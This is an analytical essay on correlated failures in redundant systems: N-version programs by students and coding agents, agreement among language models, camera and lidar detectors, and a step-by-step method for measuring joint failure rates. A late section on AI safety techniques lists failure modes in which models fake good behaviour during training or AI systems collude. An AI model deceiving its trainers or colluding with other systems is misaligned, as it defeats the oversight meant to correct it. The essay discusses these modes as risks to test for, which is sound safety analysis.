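Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But at least two programs failed on 1,255 of the inputs, and eight failed on two of them. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates from the individual failure rates that this would have happened on only about 127 inputs if the programs had failed independently. Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis of independent failures with 99% confidence.

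Some programs written at different universities failed on the same inputs. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one California program failed on all of them. These shared failures were about a third of the California program's 936. In another case, more than one student, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, forgot that the angle between them can be 180 degrees as well as zero. This mistake caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program failed whenever the second did.

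Some supporters of N-version programming disputed the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements about it. One reasonable objection is that students make more mistakes than professionals, and according to Shape of Code, later studies with human programmers had much lower error rates. However, the program by the group's most experienced real-time programmer also shared several faults with others. Knight and Leveson suggest that testing may even increase the proportion of remaining faults that are shared, because compilers and tests tend to catch the careless slips that only one person makes.

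Knight and Leveson's counts also show that redundancy can be useful even when failures are clearly dependent. The average program failed on 702 inputs, and the average pair failed together on 13. That is about 36 times the number expected if the programs failed independently, but only 1/54 of the number for a single program. They concluded that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts, and advised against using it in crucial systems until more evidence was available.

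### The same experiment with coding agents

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, June 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents, which are language models connected to tools for writing and running code. The study combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages (Pascal, Python and Rust) into 69 configurations. Each configuration received the original specification and wrote one program. The acceptance test again had 200 cases, and the main test had a million.

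Of the 69 configurations, 48 passed the acceptance test. Twelve of the others did not deliver the required program, five delivered one that crashed, and four delivered one that gave a wrong output. Of the 48 programs that passed, 27 never failed in the main test, and the worst failed on 10,469 inputs.

At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they failed independently. The excess was much larger within each language. Each language had 419 shared failures, compared with 24 expected for Python, five for Rust and three for Pascal. Shape of Code gives slightly different counts for each language but reaches the same conclusion.

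The number 419 recurs because one group of programs failed on the same inputs in all three languages. The 21 programs that failed at least once form 210 pairs, and in 121 of them both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. Of those 121 pairs, 87 had programs from different agent systems and 81 had programs in different languages.

Most of these failures came from one mistake in geometry. The program has to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, so it should find the smallest circle that encloses them. Many of the agents' programs instead found the circumcircle, which passes through all three points and can be much larger. For points at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest enclosing circle has a radius of 5, but the circumcircle has a radius of 13. If the permitted radius is 6, the points fit, but a program that uses the circumcircle will report that they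 do not.

Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. This explains a smaller fault well, because the specification did not say which of two angles to compare and limited precision made the choice matter. It explains the circle mistake less well, because whether points fit inside a circle is not ambiguous. The agents seem to have used a familiar formula for a slightly different problem. If so, a clearer specification might not have prevented the mistake, and a test with a long, thin triangle would have been more useful.

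### What voting achieved

Ron and colleagues then formed all 17,296 possible groups of three programs and counted a group as failing on an input when at least two of its members failed. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, and 11,844 of the groups, or 68%, had no failures. However, the 95th percentile fell only from 429 failures to 419.

The published counts are detailed enough to explain this. Only one way of dividing the 21 failing programs gives exactly 121 identical pairs: sixteen programs with the same failures, a separate pair with the same failures as each other, and three programs that match no other. The remaining correlations and failure counts imply that two of those three also failed on the sixteen programs' 419 inputs, in addition to many others. Eighteen of the 48 programs therefore failed on the same 419 inputs, and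 a group of three fails on all 419 if it contains at least two of the eighteen. The number of such groups is:

(153 pairs × 30 other programs) + 816 groups of three = 5,406

These 5,406 groups make up over 99% of the 5,452 that had failures. The other 46 contain the separate pair, whose two programs failed together on just ten inputs.

Voting therefore eliminated almost every failure except the shared one on the 419 inputs. On all other inputs, a single program averaged about 230 failures and a group of three about 0.03. On the 419 inputs, voting only reduced the chance of failure from 37.5% for a randomly chosen program to 31% for a random group of three. Groups of three averaged 131 failures, but each group had 419, ten or none.

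The published counts from 1986 allow the same calculation for the students' programs:

| | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs with no failures | 6 | 27 |
| Inputs on which at least two failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Same, if independent | 127 | 115 |
| Average failures of one program | 702 | 387 |
| Average failures of a group of three | 37 | 131 |

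The agents' programs failed less often individually, but voting groups of three failed more than three times as often as the same size groups of students' programs. Voting reduced failures about 19-fold for the students' programs and threefold for the agents'. The comparison is rough because both averages depend heavily on a few programs and the two experiments used different random inputs. Still, it suggests that a low failure rate for each element is a poor guide to how much voting will help.

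Ron and colleagues call their results the strongest evidence to date that N-version programming with coding agents is useful. The results support this for failures that few programs share. They also show that programs from a single agent system can be an alternative to diversity. None of the eleven admitted programs from OpenAI's Codex failed, so a vote among any three of them would have made no errors on this test. A project could learn this only by testing the programs against a reliable reference, which it may not have.

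### Other generated programs

The interceptor experiment covers only one program. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) covers 224 programming-contest problems, twelve models, five languages and three styles of prompt. The researchers discarded programs that failed a few basic tests, then compared the rest on ordinary inputs and on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input. On average, about 66% of program pairs shared significantly more failures than expected on ordinary inputs, and 72% did on edge cases. Some of this excess arises because some tests are harder than others, the effect Eckhardt and Lee described.

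The share of programs that passed every test for a problem was 88%. A vote among three raised this to 90%, and a vote among five to 91%. These gains were 43% and 44% of what independent failures would have allowed. What the programs had in common made a difference:

| Three programs from | Share of the possible gain achieved |
|---|---|
| The same model | 27% |
| Different models | 44% |
| The same language | 37% |
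| Different languages | 44% |
| The same style of prompt | 41% |
| Different styles of prompt | 44% |

Using different models clearly helped most. But the most reliable pair reached 97%, below the 98% that its better model reached alone. A team should therefore test its best single model before paying for several. Nogueira and colleagues did not include the largest models of the time, so the percentages may not hold for current models.

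They also read about 650 faulty programs. For one problem about connections on a grid, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most of them had the same flaw. They looked only at overall quantities, such as the size of the grid, and ignored how its values were arranged. Their failures were common-cause but not always common-mode. An assessor who looked only at test results could mistake the different patterns for diversity and miss the shared cause, and a different mix of inputs could make the same programs fail together.

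### Language models that answer questions

When language models judge or answer questions directly, a useful measure is how often two models give the same wrong answer. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues measured this on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice tests, one with 71 models and about 14,000 questions and the other with 349 models and about 12,000 questions. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first leaderboard and 42% on the second. Random choices among the wrong answers would have matched 33% and 13% of the time.

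If an adjudicator compares two such models and flags any disagreement, a 60% match means that it misses three in five of their joint errors. The match rate does not measure how often joint errors occur, because it leaves out every question that at least one model answered correctly, so two very accurate models could have a 100% match and very few joint errors.

When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer more often if they were more accurate overall, even after the researchers allowed for shared developers and other similarities. On the smaller leaderboard, their regression predicts 60% agreement for two models of average accuracy and 74% for two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate. A shared developer added two percentage points on that leaderboard and seven on the larger one, where a shared base architecture added another eight. But a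 Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

This seems to contradict Nogueira and colleagues, who found that stronger models had more distinct failures. Both results may be right, because Nogueira and colleagues measured whether programs failed on the same tests, not whether they gave the same wrong output. Strong models might fail together on fewer questions but give the same wrong answer to a larger share of them, for instance because those questions have one very tempting wrong answer or an error in the answer key.

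Gorbett and colleagues measured how often a claim is false when two models both accept it, which is more relevant to a panel of checkers. They used probes that read from a model's internal activity whether it treats a claim as true. Between 5% and 18% of the jointly accepted claims were false, depending on the dataset. Pairs from different model families had less correlated errors on average, but the difference was much less clear among models of similar size.

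In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro reports much higher correlations for forecasts. Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probabilities of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The pairwise correlations between their errors were 0.82, 0.75 and 0.74. Some models may have seen the outcomes in training, so Spiro also removed the questions that all three had answered correctly with extreme confidence. The average correlation for the remaining 414 questions was 0.78.

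These figures probably overstate how much the models' mistakes have in common. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. Every model's error includes the same outcome, which pushes the errors in the same direction. Suppose half the events happen, and two forecasters always answer near 50%, with unrelated random variation of about 15 percentage points. Their errors would have a correlation of about 0.92, although the forecasters share only a lack of knowledge. A better sign of a shared bias is that all three models overestimated the chance that events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

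*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) examines whether agreement is a good reason to trust an answer, mostly using repeated answers from one model, the language-model equivalent of identical copies. On 77% of the difficult science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time, and on nearly half of those questions that answer was wrong. A vote among copies would therefore have accepted many wrong answers by a wide margin.

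A smaller part of the audit compares GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 of the questions. The last column allows for each model's habit of preferring certain answer positions:

| GPT-4.1 compared with | Both wrong | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 67% | 31% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 71% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 | 50% | 27% |

With so few joint errors, the percentages are very uncertain, and the result for Opus could be due to chance. All four models were wrong on six of the 46 questions. Given their individual accuracies, fewer than four would be expected if their errors were independent. Ding warns that some questions appear to be ambiguous or to have the wrong answer in the key, so some of these shared errors may be correct answers.

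### Cameras, lidar and image classifiers

Supporters of separate sensor channels expect them to do better than this, because cameras and lidar work on different physical principles. Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, provide a direct test. They ran a camera-only detector and a lidar-only detector on the same scenes from nuScenes, a public driving dataset, and recorded which of them found each of 187,544 labelled objects. Their published shares give the following rates:

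| Distance | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Both miss | Both miss, if independent | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 5.2% | 2.9% | 0.16 |
| 10–30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 19.7% | 13.2% | 0.29 |
| 30–50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 35.2% | 26.6% | 0.36 |
| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 58.3% | 47.9% | 0.51 |
| All | 53.6% | 39.8% | 31.2% | 21.3% | 0.40 |

At every distance, the camera and lidar detectors missed the same objects more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Within 10 metres, the lidar detector missed 28% of the objects that the camera detector missed, compared with 16% of all objects. A small, distant or partly hidden object gives a camera few pixels and a lidar few reflections, so it is hard for both to detect. The joint failure rate was 37% for pedestrians and 26% for trucks.

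Lidar still found about 72% of the nearby objects that the camera missed, and the camera found two-thirds of those that the lidar missed. The camera was the only sensor to find 17% of traffic cones, compared with 3% of trucks, because a small cone reflects few laser pulses.

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* argues that cameras and lidar fail almost independently in fog. Even if that is right, the two detectors that Cao and colleagues tested still missed some of the same objects because of their size and distance. Cao and colleagues did not test radar, break the results down by weather or count false detections, so their data do not test the rest of the argument.

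The miss rates are far too high for a safety function, partly because the researchers counted every labelled object in single frames, including distant ones that a car could safely ignore. Nobody knows how the overlap would change in much better detectors. Suppose each channel missed one nearby object in 20,000. If the correlation stayed at 0.16, both channels would miss about one in 125,000. If the joint miss rate instead stayed at 1.8 times the rate expected from independent channels, both would miss about one in 220 million. In the table, as the detectors' miss rates fall, the correlation falls and the ratio to the independent rate rises. The joint miss rate for better detectors may therefore lie between these two figures, which differ by a factor of nearly 2,000.

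Image classifiers give some evidence on whether using different types of model reduces shared errors when the sensor is the same. Li, Sarna and Lin (2025), in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, trained several types of model on the same 2,000 small photographs. The errors of two convolutional networks, a standard design for images, were strongly correlated with each other but only weakly correlated with those of the other types, such as models built from decision trees. Gottschalk and colleagues found almost no benefit from varying the design of neural networks, so a larger change of method may be necessary. However, Li and colleagues did not try to make their models accurate, and a poor model can have unusual errors because it makes so many.

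*Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (2026) proposes a single score for a group of detectors. The score is 1 minus the share of an image's results that every detector gets wrong, averaged over all images. This is the best the group could achieve with an adjudicator that always picks a correct detector when there is one. Real adjudicators do worse, and an average over images could hide a type of pedestrian that all the detectors miss.

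### From benchmarks to safety functions

Evidence from deployed safety systems is thin. In 2018, Berk listed the statistical dependence between different sensor technologies' errors as a problem not yet fully solved. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* recommends modelling such dependence explicitly, but its examples, such as a slippery road that impairs both steering and braking, don't show how often joint failures occur. For conventional software, Knight and Leveson cite a report by Taylor that about half of the redundant systems in practical use in Europe contained common faults. That figure doesn't measure how often the faults caused a joint failure.

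The benchmark results are still good reason not to assume independence by default. Students' programs, agents' programs, language models and sensor channels all failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and the causes also occur outside tests. For example, small objects are hard for both cameras and lidar on any road. A manufacturer who claims that two channels fail independently should therefore have to show it.

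The sixteen agent-written programs whose failures were identical across a million inputs will very probably fail together whenever they receive the same kind of triangle. But the rate of 419 in a million depends on how the researchers drew their random points, and real radar data could contain far more or far fewer of these triangles.

Benchmarks may overstate or understate dependence between AI elements, so their figures are not a cautious upper limit. Researchers often choose difficult problems, and errors in answer keys can look like shared failures, both of which can make dependence appear higher. It can appear too low when the benchmark uses contest problems, because their precise specifications remove one common source of shared mistakes. Possenti and colleagues found that public driving datasets also leave out most calibration and firmware faults, which can affect several sensors at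 once.

To turn a benchmark result into a failure rate, engineers also need to know how many demands the test represents. Each of Knight and Leveson's test inputs represented an unusual radar event. If one such event occurs every ten minutes, a million inputs correspond to about 20 years of operation. The objects in nuScenes can't be converted this way because the same pedestrian can appear in many consecutive frames.

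## How to determine the extent to which each element is affected

Benchmark results for other people's networks can't supply the joint failure rate of a particular system, so its engineers have to measure that rate themselves. A workable procedure takes one failure mode at a time:

1. List what the elements share.
2. Define the failure mode so precisely that two people would count the same failures.
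3. Cause it deliberately, at several severities.
4. Run every element on the same cases.
5. Record how often each element fails, how often they fail together, and whether their wrong outputs match.
6. Replace a shared part and repeat the test.

This section uses the example of a car that drives into fog. The car has a camera network, a lidar network and a radar tracker, which groups radar reflections into objects and follows them over time. Numbers labelled "illustrative" are invented.

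### List what the elements share

Suppose the engineers trace the history of each element. They find that the camera and lidar networks were trained on labels that followed the same annotation guide, that neither training set contains much fog, and that all three elements take the time from the same clock. Each finding suggests a failure mode to test. Fog should be one of the first tested because it weakens the signals of both the camera and lidar and is rare in their networks' training data.

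The number of shared items is a poor guide to how much they matter. Li and colleagues trained eight models to predict California house prices and withheld a different input from each. Four of the models had lost fairly unimportant inputs, such as the number of households, and their errors were strongly correlated because all four still relied on location and income. Two elements with many different inputs can therefore fail together if they depend on the same one or two inputs.

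Li and colleagues also fine-tuned several pretrained image models on four datasets. When they switched pretrained models, the error rates on the four datasets tended to rise or fall together. This shows that a weak pretrained model can harm every system built on it, but a joint test is needed to show whether two such systems fail on the same inputs.

### Define the failure mode

Engineers who find that an element fails in dense fog should state the visibility in metres, because researchers use the word "dense" differently. *Seeing Through Fog Without Seeing Fog* (2019) counts fog as dense when visibility is below 100 metres, while *FogDrive* (Panwar, Varshney and Patil, 2026) uses the word for a visibility of about 50 metres.

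Even then, one figure means different things for different sensors. Panwar and colleagues define visibility as the distance at which an object's contrast falls to 5% of its value in clear air. Contrast decays exponentially with distance, at a rate α that depends on the fog, so the visibility V satisfies:

e^(−αV) = 0.05, which gives V ≈ 3/α

With α = 0.06 per metre, V is 50 metres. A lidar pulse crosses the fog twice, so the fog multiplies the signal from an object at distance R by e^(−2αR). At 50 metres, 0.25% of the clear-air signal remains. In simulated fog of this density, the lidar received almost nothing from beyond 36 metres.

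The definition should also reflect what the car needs. If a car travelling at 50 km/h starts to brake half a second after a detection and slows at 6 metres per second squared, it travels about 23 metres before it stops. The engineers might therefore count a failure whenever a vehicle in the car's lane comes within 30 metres before the element has located it to within 2 metres of its true position. This rule works for all three elements, although one produces boxes in an image and another produces tracks.

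False alarms need a separate definition. *First-principles Based 3D Virtual Simulation Testing for Discovering SOTIF Corner Cases* (2024) found that simulated fog made a lidar detector both miss objects and report false ones. Fog close to the sensor can reflect more light than a distant vehicle does.

### Cause it at several severities

Real fog comes with its own lighting and traffic, so a comparison between a foggy day and a clear one mixes several causes. Panwar and colleagues avoid this by simulation. Their dataset contains 666 scenes of 20 seconds each, and every scene exists in clear air and at three fog densities. They ran a camera detector that had learned only from clear images:

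| Visibility | Vehicles found | Reported vehicles that were real |
|---|---|---|
| Clear air | 62% | 81% |
| 165 m | 56% | 82% |
| 100 m | 44% | 78% |
| 50 m | 25% | 69% |

Most of the detector's failures were silent, because it simply reported fewer vehicles.

A lidar detector trained in light fog degraded differently. Its average precision was 91 out of 100 at 165 metres' visibility and 89 at 100 metres, then fell to 76 at 50 metres. These figures can't be compared directly with the camera's, because they come from a different measure and cover only vehicles within 40 metres. Testing at one severity isn't enough, because a test at 100 metres alone would have suggested that fog hardly affects the lidar.

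The engineers cannot fill in the radar's row from this dataset. Panwar and colleagues left the radar signals unchanged because a radar wavelength of about 4 millimetres is around a hundred times the size of the largest fog droplets. That is sensible for a simulator, but it means that a radar tracker's equal performance at every fog density does not show that it tolerates fog. The engineers need recordings from real fog or from a fog chamber, which *Seeing Through Fog Without Seeing Fog* used to compare sensors.

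The choice of fog model can also change the result. *Effect of Fog Particle Size Distribution on 3D Object Detection* (2024) compared lidar fog simulated from droplet sizes with the usual simpler method, which uses only visibility. Detection accuracy was similar in moderate fog but clearly different in strong fog. The simulation is therefore least certain at the severities that cause most failures. Engineers can check for this with little extra work by running the densest setting with two fog models.

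### Run every element on the same cases

Suppose one team finds that the camera network fails in 60% of foggy scenes, and another team finds that the lidar network fails in 30% of different ones. The two networks might never fail together, or the camera might fail every time the lidar does. For failure rates p₁ and p₂, Gorbett and colleagues give the general limits:

max(0, p₁ + p₂ − 1) ≤ rate at which both fail ≤ min(p₁, p₂)

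Here that means anything from 0 to 30%. Only a test on the same scenes can narrow the range.

Testing only the combined system isn't enough to determine how much each element is affected. When Panwar and colleagues added radar to a detector that already combined camera and lidar, its average precision in the densest fog rose from 65.5 to 66.3. That gain doesn't show how many of the vehicles missed by the other two sensors the radar would have found alone, and a claim of redundancy depends on that number. Engineers should therefore save each element's output before the system combines it with the others.

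### Record the failures

Suppose the engineers run all three elements on the same 1,000 scenes at each severity. The numbers of failures are illustrative:

| Element | Clear air | 165 m | 100 m | 50 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera network | 20 | 60 | 250 | 600 |
| Lidar network | 10 | 20 | 60 | 300 |
| Radar tracker | 40 | 40 | 40 | 50 |
| Camera and lidar both | 5 | 8 | 30 | 240 |
| All three | 2 | 2 | 4 | 27 |
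| All three, if independent | under 1 | under 1 | under 1 | 9 |

At 100 metres of visibility, the lidar network fails in only 12% of the scenes where the camera network fails. At 50 metres the figure is 40%, so the pair loses much of its redundancy when the camera network is least reliable. Every network also fails in two scenes in clear air. Those failures must have a cause other than poor visibility, and someone should examine them.

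The engineers then check whether the wrong outputs match. Suppose that in 200 of the 240 scenes where the camera and lidar networks both fail, both report an empty lane, while in the other 40 the lidar network reports a false object a few metres ahead. Five in six of these joint failures are then common-mode, and comparing the two outputs would not reveal them. The radar tracker may fail in another way, detecting the vehicle but placing it in the next lane, because radar measures direction coarsely.

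After repeating this for other failure modes, the engineers can put the results in one table. These figures are illustrative too:

| Failure mode | Camera fails | Lidar fails | Radar fails | All three fail | Do wrong outputs match? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog, 50 m visibility | 60% | 30% | 5% | 2.7% | Usually |
| Low sun | 45% | 2% | 4% | 0.1% | Rarely |
| Vehicle mostly hidden by another | 50% | 45% | 20% | 12% | Usually |
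| Clock half a second late | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | Always |

Each percentage assumes that the failure mode is present, so the engineers must multiply it by how often that mode occurs. If one encounter in 1,000 happens in such fog, fog causes 2.7 joint failures per 100,000 encounters. A clock fault that affects one encounter in a million causes 0.09 per 100,000, although it is much more likely to cause a joint failure when it happens. These two frequencies are also illustrative. The frequency of a rare fault may be harder to estimate than the rest of the row.

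### Replace a shared part and retest

The table shows that elements fail together but not why. To find the cause, the engineers change one shared part and rerun the same scenes. Suppose they relabel the lidar data under a separate annotation guide, and joint camera-lidar failures at 50 metres fall only from 240 to 235. If adding foggy images to the camera's training data then cuts them to 120, the gap in the training data mattered much more than the guide.

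Panwar and colleagues retrained a camera detector on foggy images. At 50 metres' visibility, the retrained detector found 59% of vehicles, compared with 25% for the original. That was slightly below the original's rate in clear air, and at 100 metres the retrained detector exceeded that rate. Most of the extra misses in fog therefore came from the training data, not from lost light. Using software to remove fog from the images before detection raised the figure at 50 metres to at most 44%. The program that best reproduced the clear images was no better for detection than a 2009 method that needs no training. A test should therefore measure missed detections directly, because picture quality was a poor substitute.

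A fix for one severity can cause failures at another. A lidar detector trained in dense fog scored about 1 point higher in average precision in dense fog than the one trained in light fog, but about 4 points lower in moderate fog. The engineers should rerun the whole row after each change.

Retraining also involves chance, so one new network is weak evidence. Gottschalk and colleagues tested all eight combinations of shared or separate data, designs and starting weights, and repeated each ten times. They trained every network on only half of the available data so that pairs sharing data would not learn from twice as much as pairs with separate data. Separate data made the letter networks' failures less correlated but also lowered their average accuracy from about 91% to 90%. If a replacement element fails more often than the original, it can lower the correlation without lowering the joint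 failure rate.

### A table for AI safety techniques

The same kind of table can describe AI safety methods. Many AI developers hope to combine several imperfect methods so that one works when another fails. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives the example of ten techniques that each fail with probability 0.1. The probability that all ten fail together is one in ten billion if the failures are independent, but one in ten if they are perfectly correlated.

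Dung and Mai compare seven techniques:

- **Human feedback** trains a model to give answers that people rate highly.
- **AI feedback** replaces the human raters with a model that follows written principles.
- **Weak-to-strong** training uses a weaker supervisor to teach a stronger model.
- **Debate** has two models argue in front of a human judge.
- **Representation engineering** alters the internal activity linked to concepts such as honesty.
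- **Scientist AI** is a proposed system that explains and predicts but pursues no goals.
- **Iterated amplification** has a person split hard tasks into easier ones for AI systems, then trains a stronger system on the results.

The table gives their judgement of which failure modes affect each technique. An asterisk marks a cell that conflicts with their written explanation.

| Failure mode | Human feedback | AI feedback | Weak-to-strong | Debate | Representation engineering | Scientist AI | Iterated amplification |
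|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers won't accept the cost | No | No | No | Unclear | No | Yes | Yes |
| Capabilities jump or become extreme | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Unclear* | No |
| Models fake good behaviour early in training | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | No* |
| AI systems collude | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Unclear | No* |
| Narrow training causes broad misbehaviour | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
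| Checking a task is no easier than doing it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Good behaviour doesn't carry over to new situations | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

The three techniques on the left fit current training methods most easily, and they share almost every weakness. AI feedback and weak-to-strong training have identical columns. Dung and Mai conclude that relying on these three carries high risk, which seems right if the individual judgements are correct.

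These conflicts affect their other conclusions. They call iterated amplification promising because it has few failure modes, but they also write that its AI systems may deceive or collude. Counting those would raise its total from two to four. They also recommend combining debate with representation engineering, and at one point write that representation engineering avoids the problem of carrying good behaviour over to new situations. They contradict this in both their table and their detailed explanation. If those are right, the combination leaves that problem unsolved.

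Dung and Mai call the analysis exploratory, and it contains no failure rates. Two techniques with a "Yes" in the same row might fail on entirely different occasions. Some columns can't be combined as they stand, because Scientist AI requires building the model differently from the start. The table is best used as step one of the procedure, to show where to test.

At least one row looks testable now. Researchers have made models misbehave broadly by fine-tuning them on insecure code. They could vary the amount of this training, apply each technique to copies of the same model, and count the harmful behaviours that survive several techniques. Early deception would be much harder to test, because a model that researchers have trained to deceive may not resemble one that learned to deceive on its own.

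### Why pairwise figures are not enough

A team with many elements may be tempted to measure only pairs. Suppose elements A, B and C each fail half the time. In each column below, the four cases are equally likely:

| Case | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None fails | All three fail |
| 2 | A and B fail | Only A fails |
| 3 | A and C fail | Only B fails |
| 4 | B and C fail | Only C fails |

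In both systems, each element fails in two cases out of four, and any two elements fail together in one case out of four, as they would if their failures were independent. But all three never fail together in system 1, while in system 2 they do in one case out of four. If all three were fully independent, they would fail together in one case out of eight. No calculation from single and pairwise rates can distinguish the two systems, because those rates are the same in both.

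Failure counts for pairs of elements can sometimes set useful limits on how often all the elements fail together. In the fog example, the radar tracker fails in 50 scenes at 50 metres. If the camera network also fails in 40 of those scenes and the lidar network in 30, all three must fail together in at least 20 scenes and at most 30. The actual number was 27. These limits are tight because the radar seldom fails, and they may be much wider for a large group of elements that fail often.

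### Joint failures among 67 language models

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 67 language models from 21 providers problems from MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics questions. All 67 models gave wrong answers to the same 17 of the 330 problems that every model answered, an all-fail rate of 5.2%.

Chen then predicted the all-fail rate from how often pairs of models were wrong together. The method gives each model a hidden score on every question and counts the model as wrong if the score falls below a threshold. The scores follow a normal distribution, with correlations set to match those pairwise rates. The predicted all-fail rate was 2.1% with one average correlation for all pairs and 2.3% with a separate correlation for each pair. The measured rate was more than twice as high as either prediction.

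A simple model explains how this can happen. Suppose a fraction s of questions defeats every model, and on the rest each of m models fails independently with probability q. The all-fail rate is:

s + (1 − s)qᵐ

With s = 5% and q = 20%, two models fail together on 8.8% of questions and five models on 5.03%. Adding more models can't bring the rate below 5%, whereas in the normal model it falls toward zero as the group grows. Chen's data fit this pattern. In randomly chosen groups, the measured rate matched the prediction for two models, and the gap between the measured and predicted rates widened steadily as the groups grew.

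The type of correlation also matters. The hidden scores had an average correlation of 0.78, but the correlation between the models' right-or-wrong results was 0.53. Using the lower number in the prediction gives an all-fail rate of 0.16% and makes the real rate look 32 times too high. Chen reports making this mistake in an earlier version of the analysis.

The all-fail rate is based on only 17 events, so its 95% interval is wide, from 3.0% to 8.1%. Some of the 17 questions that all 67 models failed may also have wrong answers in the key. If nine did, the rate would drop to 2.4%, although the prediction would drop somewhat as well. Seventeen questions are few enough to check by hand. The result has some support elsewhere, since a harder mathematics set had 13 all-fail cases in 298 problems and a programming set had 5 in 63.

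Multiple-choice questions can hide joint failures. Chen found that none of 130 multiple-choice science questions was failed by every model, but when the models had to answer 79 of these questions without options, all of them failed on 10. One lucky guess removes a question from the all-fail count, even if no model knows the answer. If 52 models guess at random among four options, the chance that every guess is wrong is about one in three million. Language models graded the answers given without options, so the count of 10 may contain errors.

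### Individual errors and correlated errors

When two elements fail together too often, the engineers can either make each one better or make them more different. Gorbett and colleagues separate the two contributions with an exact formula, in which ρ is the correlation between the two elements' failures:

rate at which both fail = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second comes from correlation. In the illustrative fog test at 50 metres, the camera and lidar networks both fail in 24% of scenes. Chance accounts for 18 points and correlation for 6, where ρ is about 0.27. Removing the correlation would eliminate only a quarter of the joint failures, so improving the individual networks would help more.

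For reliable elements, the correlation term is instead larger than the chance term. If each network failed once in 1,000 scenes and ρ were still 0.27, the correlation term would be about 270 times as large.

Gorbett and colleagues applied the formula to pairs of language models that judged the same claims. Reading the models' internal activity instead of their written answers cut the share of false claims that both accepted from 13.3% to 9.1%. Nearly all of the drop came from the chance term, which fell from 9.3 to 5.4 points, while the correlation term barely changed. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 but reduced shared errors only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the models, shared errors didn't fall.

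These calculations require the right answers, which engineers often lack once a system is in use. Gorbett and colleagues offer a partial check that works without them. They ask each model about two claims of which exactly one is true, such as "61 is larger than 72" and "61 is smaller than 72". If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. The rate of shared errors is therefore at least as high as the rate of such cases.

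The check misses consistent errors. If both models accept that 61 is larger and reject that it is smaller, their answers look like correct ones. Among written answers, after correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, the check caught 30% to 78% of shared errors, depending on the dataset. No method can recover the rest from unlabelled answers alone without further assumptions.

A similar check might work for sensors. A vehicle can't vanish for a tenth of a second, so if the camera and lidar networks both lose it in one frame and detect it again in the next, they probably shared a failure. This check would miss a vehicle that neither network ever detects.

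### How much the test can prove

If the true joint failure rate is r, the chance of seeing no joint failure in n independent tests is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the usual upper bound at 95% confidence:

r ≈ 3/n

A thousand foggy scenes without a joint failure therefore show only that the rate in such fog is probably below 0.3%. By the same rule, the all-fail rate in Chen's study could be as high as 2.3%, even though none of the 130 questions produced an all-fail case. The study's two-sided interval extends to about 3%.

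Creating the fog deliberately makes this bound more useful. If one encounter in 1,000 happens in fog, a joint failure rate below 0.3% in fog means fewer than three joint failures per million encounters from this cause. It would take about a million encounters in random driving to get the same thousand in fog. This method works only for failure modes on the engineers' list, and it requires a good estimate of how often fog occurs.

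The tests have to be independent, but video frames from the same scene are not. The test portion of Panwar and colleagues' dataset has 19,970 frames but only 100 scenes. Counting each frame as a separate test would give a bound of 0.015%, while counting each scene gives 3%. A long scene may contain several unrelated vehicles, so the correct bound is between the two, probably much closer to 3%.

A large table also needs more conservative bounds. If it contains 20 upper limits at 95% confidence, on average one of them will be wrong. To be 95% confident in all 20 at once, the engineers can divide the permitted 5% error by 20, which raises each bound from 3/n to about 6/n. Gottschalk and colleagues make the same correction when they test several subsystems separately.

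Running more tests does not help if the tests have the same blind spots as the elements. In Panwar and colleagues' dataset, a vehicle receives a label only if a simulated lidar registers at least five points on it. A vehicle too distant or too well hidden for the lidar gets no label, so the test would not count a failure when both networks miss it. Panwar and colleagues checked the labels against the simulator's record of which pixels belong to vehicles. The labels covered at least 99% of vehicles within about 40 metres but only 88% overall, so they are adequate for the 30-metre rule in the example but not for testing distant vehicles. The dataset also has no pedestrians or cyclists. On a test track, engineers could avoid the labelling problem by fitting the target vehicles with satellite positioning, which none of the three elements uses to detect them.

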